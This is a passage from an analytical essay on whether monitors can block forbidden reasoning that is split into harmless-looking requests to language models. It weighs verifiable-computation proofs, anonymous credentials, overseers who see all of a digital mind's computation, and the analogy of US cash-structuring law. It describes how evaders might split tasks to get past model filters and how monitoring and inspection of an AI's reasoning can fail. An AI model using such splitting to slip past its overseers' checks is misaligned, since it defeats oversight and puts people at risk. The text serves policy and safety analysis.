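The main tool is incrementally verifiable computation, which *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) traces to Valiant (2008). In a long computation that repeats the same kind of step, each step produces a short proof that the current state is correct. Anyone who continues the computation can update the proof without redoing the earlier steps. In one common construction, the proof for step 100 shows that step 100 was done correctly and that the prover had a valid proof for step 99. That proof covered step 98 in the same way, and so on back to the start. In *Nova*, Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla reduced the prover's work with folding, which merges two claims of the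 same form into one so that the prover doesn't have to build a complete proof at every step.

For a thought predicate, the state could be a committed list of everything the reasoner has obtained. Each step would add one piece and check that f doesn't follow from the updated list. The final proof would cover the whole history without revealing any of it, and would take no longer to check after a thousand pieces than after ten.

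In *Proof of Source of Funds*, Kavousi, Seres and Wang (2026) build something similar for cryptocurrency. A user proves that a deposit came from approved sources, such as a regulated exchange, through a chain of genuine transfers. The proof also shows that no address ever passed on more approved money than it had received by that time. Updating the proof takes about 1.8 seconds per transfer, and checking it takes about 1.5 milliseconds however long the chain is. The proof hides the intermediate addresses and which approved sources the money came from.

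The user chooses which transfers go into the proof, so someone who has received stolen money can leave that transfer out. This is fine for money because the proof only has to show that this particular deposit has a clean source. A thought predicate, however, has to cover everything the reasoner knows. If the reasoner leaves fact a off the list, the proof that f doesn't follow from the list is still valid, but it doesn't show whether f follows from everything the reasoner knows.

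A provider can prevent omissions within its own service by making each request depend on the record of the previous ones. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed to let websites ban or restrict anonymous users. Each user keeps a private record, and the website stores only commitments to these records. When a user acts, they prove that their new record is a correct update of an earlier one, without revealing which one. They also reveal the earlier record's serial number, which the website accepts only once, so nobody can go back to the record they had before a ban. The website can check a proof in less than 4 milliseconds.

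The same method could enforce the a, b, f rule without a file on each user:

1. Everyone receives one credential with an empty record.
2. A user who asks for a proves that f doesn't follow from their record with a added. The provider releases a and accepts the new commitment, and the old record's serial number is used up.
3. If the user later asks for b, the only record they can still use contains a. No valid proof exists, so the provider doesn't release b.

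The provider sees both requests but can't tell that they came from the same person, unless the wording reveals it. The check is the same closure test, so it needs the same written rules. The provider also has to label each answer with the pieces it contains.

Like any compliance proof, this one covers only what was committed, so it leaves out library books and other providers' models. It also covers one credential at a time, so two friends can still obtain a and b separately. It doesn't help if one person can get a second credential. Shih and colleagues point out that a ban doesn't work if the banned user can open a new account. They suggest checking identity at sign-up, or restricting new accounts until they have earned a reputation.

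### The privacy cost of compulsory linkage

The most direct way to link a person's activities is to require everyone to identify themselves. Some of the alternatives that Isak and Dressman list, such as linking accounts by payment card or device, also do this, but less well. *ShadowBlock* (2025) warns that tying what people post online to their real identities may discourage them from speaking freely. Shih and colleagues call anonymity essential for expressing dissent.

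Questions to a language model may need more protection than public posts. People ask about illnesses, debts, their faith and their marriages, often before they have decided what they think. If McCarthy-Jones is right that internet searches can be part of thinking, a compulsory record of someone's questions is partly a record of their thoughts. The judge could never delete the record, so someone could later steal it or use legal power to demand it.

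Identification burdens everyone who uses the service, but it helps only against attacks in which one person needs several popular pieces from providers that share their records. It also doesn't reveal who will pool their answers. Two identified strangers can send exactly the same requests as two identified accomplices, so the two-worlds result still applies.

How much linkage adds to the intrusion depends on what a provider already does. Many users have a paid account with a stored history, and checking that history for dangerous combinations reveals little that the provider couldn't already see. Combining records from several accounts or companies is much more intrusive. Brown and colleagues' monitor doesn't need anyone's real name to form its clusters, but it compares each person's conversations with everyone else's.

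Anonymous credentials are the least intrusive option if they work at scale. Someone still has to check each person's identity once, which excludes people without documents, but afterwards nobody needs to keep a list of that person's questions. However, the provider can't investigate an attack by looking up the attacker's other requests.

A provider could also limit the identity check to the least requested piece of each task, since keeping one piece from the evader is enough to stop the task. People who want that piece would have to identify themselves and show a legitimate use for it. In the balanced case, this would apply to 91 of the 365 matching requests, and everyone else could stay anonymous. The provider would then depend on its vetting, because an evader who passed it could collect the remaining pieces anonymously.

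## What the evader must still do, and whether splitting can itself be forbidden

After an evader has collected all the pieces, somebody still has to combine them to get f. Somebody also had to work out which pieces to ask for. Both jobs take reasoning, so a thought predicate could apply to them too.

### Planning and assembly

Planning means starting from f and working back to pieces that would yield it. A planner can do this before deriving f. For example, mathematicians knew in the 1980s that another conjecture would imply Fermat's last theorem, several years before Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. Assembly is the later step from the pieces to f. In the a, b, f example, it takes a single use of the rule.

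Glukhov and colleagues mostly consider a user who does both the planning and the assembly alone, but mention two exceptions. The user may be able to learn from the model how the pieces fit together. If the model's answers are instructions to a tool, such as an email program, the tool may combine permitted instructions into a forbidden action. Both exceptions help the judge a little, because part of the planning or assembly then happens where the provider could see it.

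A rule against deriving f has to specify whether assembling the pieces counts as deriving f. If it does, assembly breaks the rule, and a judge who sees it can test for it like any other step, so the evader gains nothing by splitting the earlier work. If it doesn't, perhaps because the rule only forbids a model to state f, the evader can obey the rule and still end up with f, so the rule fails. When a rule does cover assembly, splitting therefore defeats it only if the judge doesn't see the assembly.

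The evader might try to split the assembly too, into a hundred steps that each look trivial. But if the judge checks after every step whether the reasoner's record contains f, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some step. If f is vague, as "knows how to build such a weapon" is, people can reasonably disagree about which step that is, but a judge with a definite test will find one. This doesn't apply to a group that holds f only in shares, because no single member's record ever contains it. Someone might also follow one set of instructions and then another, and end up with a working device without understanding it. A thought predicate doesn't cover that, so preventing it would take a rule about actions.

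Forbidding the planning instead would let the judge act earlier, but it would also forbid the judge's own preparations. Spera's list of minimal unsafe sets and the lists of dangerous capabilities that experts write for monitors like Magnet are exactly what a planner wants to know.

### A judge who sees all the computation

Most of the impossibility results are about a company whose users take a model's answers away and combine them at home. An overseer who sees every computation a reasoner does is in a different position. Such complete oversight is hard to imagine for people, who can put two facts together anywhere, but it is more realistic for a digital mind that runs only on the overseer's machines.

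| Result | Service whose users assemble elsewhere | Overseer of all computation |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | limits what a judge can predict about code in an answer | limits predictions in the same way, but not definite tests on finished runs |
| All-or-nothing theorem about codes | holds if the judge sees only outputs | doesn't apply, because the overseer sees the encoding |
| Puzzles that defeat outside filters | hold within the theorems' limits | don't apply, because the overseer sees what the model locks or unlocks |
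| Safe pieces with an unsafe combination | defeats a judge who tests answers separately | remains true, but the overseer sees the combination |
| Two worlds with the same requests | holds | doesn't apply, because the overseer sees who pools what |

An overseer who can see the assembly can also act later than a company that only releases the pieces. The company loses control once it releases the second piece. An overseer who checks each step before it runs can let everyone have both pieces and block only the assembly, so people who need both for other work are unaffected.

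Encrypted computation gives the evader little protection here, since the overseer also sees the keys, unless an accomplice outside the regime holds them.

Even with a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic, the overseer still needs a test for f. Checking every step might take as much computation as the reasoning itself.

### What splitting costs

Few evaders face an overseer like that, but splitting costs them something even on an ordinary service.

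To split up forbidden reasoning, the evader must already know its structure and which requests will produce the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues describe it as a strong assumption that a user knows this. Splitting also takes more work and computation than asking one question, especially if the pieces come back in forms that don't fit together.

Partners can share the work, but any of them might expose the group. If each of eight partners independently has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

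The risk from repeated requests adds up in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each request has a 2% chance of attracting a closer look. Over 30 requests, the chance of at least one closer look is 45%. Cutting the pieces in half might make each one look more innocent, but it doubles the number of requests, and 60 requests at 1% each also carry a 45% chance. Smaller pieces help the evader only if the risk per request falls faster than the number of requests rises. A monitor that remembers earlier requests would make the later ones riskier.

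How much each cost matters depends on who is paying it. The following are rough judgments:

| Cost | Casual violator | Capable individual | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the pieces fit | usually can't meet it | can often learn enough | can recruit someone who knows |
| Extra work and computation | soon gives up | can bear it for an important goal | can divide it among members |
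| Trustworthy partners | has none | can do without them, but has less time and fewer skills | needs them, and each is a risk |
| Repeated attempts | often stops at the first refusal | can persist, but every attempt points to one person | can persist longest, but one traced attempt may expose everyone |

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) include all of these burdens. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he didn't want a written report of the payment. The casino told him it had to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks.

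Paying the whole debt this way would have taken 17 cheques. He bought eight that day. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled. He later gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques for him. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee.

### Adding up the parts

The rule Ratzlaf was avoiding is narrow, since it requires a report only above a fixed amount. One remedy for splitting is to add the parts together. Under the *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches are counted together, and money deposited over a weekend counts towards the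 next business day.

In the terms used for thought predicates, the bank is a judge with a one-day memory who needs linkage. The rule covers two $6,000 deposits made at different branches on the same day if the bank knows they come from the same customer, but it doesn't cover deposits made on different days or at different banks. Some other rules cover longer periods. For example, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) on cash received by a trade or business adds up payments for related transactions over 12 months.

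A regulator can also lower the threshold. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit renewed an order in September 2026 that requires businesses such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges in certain areas near the Mexican border to report transactions of $1,000 or more. Someone moving $160,000 without triggering a report would need at least 161 transactions instead of 16. But the order also produces reports on many ordinary customers, and people can still split payments to stay below the new threshold. The unit already encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be doing this.

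At the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury was considering a higher general threshold and rules that take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Such rules would resemble a monitor that is less strict with established users than with new ones.

### Making the splitting an offence

In 1986 Congress made splitting itself a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction, helping to structure one, or attempting either, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

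The offence has almost none of the aggregation rule's limits. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from a manual for US bank examiners, quotes a definition that covers cash in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by people acting alone or together. The sums never have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The customer's purpose separates a crime from ordinary banking, but it doesn't appear in the bank's records. The manual therefore warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. The bank has to look into the customer's history and circumstances.

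Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports. But the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this meant he must also have known that splitting was illegal. It ruled five to four that it did, and reversed his conviction.

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people split transactions for many reasons, some of them harmless. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law has also long allowed some kinds of splitting. When an 1862 act taxed cheques of $20 or more, people could legally avoid the tax by writing two cheques for $10.

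Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that Ratzlaf's conduct was hardly innocent, because anyone convicted of structuring has deliberately kept information from the government, knowing that it regulates large cash transactions. He thought this was enough for guilt, and that requiring more would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that a jury could infer what a defendant knew from how he behaved.

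Later events partly supported Blackmun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a page from a manual for prosecutors, reports that the government had to drop many pending cases because its agents generally hadn't collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reports. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the Court's stricter reading may still apply to other financial crimes whose statutes use the word.

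### Whom the law caught

The government can also confiscate structured money without convicting anyone. A Treasury inspector general's audit, TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) gives the main figures for the sample of investigations from 2012 to 2015:

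| What the investigation involved | Share |
|---|---|
| Legally earned money and no tax violation | 83% |
| Legally earned money but a tax violation | 7.5% |
| Illegal activity or an illegal source | 9.4% |

The first row covers 231 cases, in which the owners lost $17.3 million. The offence doesn't depend on where the money came from, as the IRS said in its reply, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The 83% therefore can't be read as the share of innocent people. Many of these owners may well have split their deposits to avoid reports, as the shopkeeper in Ginsburg's example did. The figure does show that a law written to stop drug money was mostly used against people with no other known offence.

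A smaller number is better evidence of mistakes about purpose. The tax lawyer Wood (2017) writes in *91% Of IRS Seizures For 'Structuring' Involve Lawful Taxpayers* that owners gave reasonable explanations in 54 cases, and that in most of those cases there was no sign that investigators followed up.

The IRS changed its policy in 2014, and Congress wrote the change into law in 2019. As Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* explains, the IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal another crime. Splitting money to evade the reports is still an offence by itself.

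### Which purpose a rule should forbid

A similar ban for thought predicates might read "nobody may divide a task in order to evade the predicate". The ban must refer to purpose because people do nearly all complicated work by dividing it into smaller tasks. But the structuring cases show that intending to avoid a judge is different from intending to do what the judge is there to prevent.

Suppose a chemist knows that a language model's filter often refuses harmless questions about a certain compound. She has no interest in weapons, but she splits her question into parts to get an answer. She would be guilty under a rule like the 1994 version of the structuring offence, because she meant to get around the filter. A rule like the 2019 limit on seizures would spare her, since she wasn't hiding any other offence. This second rule is fairer but harder to apply, because the judge must establish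 whether she wanted f.

The first rule also works only if people know what the filter forbids. Nobody can intend to evade a rule they don't know about, so a provider that keeps its predicate secret can't reasonably accuse users of splitting tasks to get around it.

### Reading the purpose directly

A court has to infer purpose from deposits, witnesses and remarks at a casino. If a mind's reasoning is open to inspection, a judge could look for the purpose itself. This may add little when the mind also assembles the pieces in the judge's view, because a judge who can reliably recognise the intention to reach f can probably recognise f as well, and could wait for it to appear. Looking for purpose helps most when the mind plans in the judge's view and leaves the assembly to someone outside that view.

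There may also be no purpose to find. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, a learning algorithm used trial and error to find which requests passed. Such a process can settle on a successful way of splitting a task without any thought about evading a rule. A planner can also send out helpers who don't know what their requests are for. A ban that covers people acting together could apply to the planner, but inspecting the helpers' minds would reveal nothing wrong.

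Even when a purpose exists, it can be hard to detect. McCarthy-Jones reported in 2019 that researchers could decode some simple intentions from brain scans. But when people played a shooting game in a scanner, researchers could predict only their intended movements, not their intention to fire, because activity linked to the emotions of firing or coming under fire swamped the signal. Recording everything that happens in an AI system is much easier than doing so in a brain, but the judge still has to interpret the recording. A detector for evasive plans might also flag a security researcher who imagines an evader's plan in order to block it.

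Minds also consider things they don't go on to do. McCarthy-Jones draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the thoughts and impulses that occur to us and the reflection by which we endorse or reject them. If a judge penalises a mind as soon as the idea of evasion occurs to it, the mind never gets the chance to reject the idea. A fair test would have to detect a plan the mind has adopted, which is presumably harder than detecting a passing thought.

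The structuring offence avoids part of this problem because it punishes an act. A customer who plans to split a deposit and then changes his mind has broken no law. Requests to a language model are usually considered acts too, although McCarthy-Jones would protect some of them as thought. But if a mind splits a problem and solves it entirely in its own reasoning, there is no act apart from the thinking, so a ban on splitting punishes thought alone.

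For human beings, such a ban would conflict with all three parts of the right to freedom of thought as McCarthy-Jones describes it. Inspecting people's reasoning for evasive purposes breaches the right not to reveal one's thoughts, and punishing a purpose that has led to no act breaches the right not to be penalized for them. A government that altered people's minds until its inspectors found no more evasive purposes would also breach the third part, the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. Developers can do something similar to an AI system through training, whether or not the system has any such right, but the training may remove only the signs of such purposes that inspectors know how to look for.
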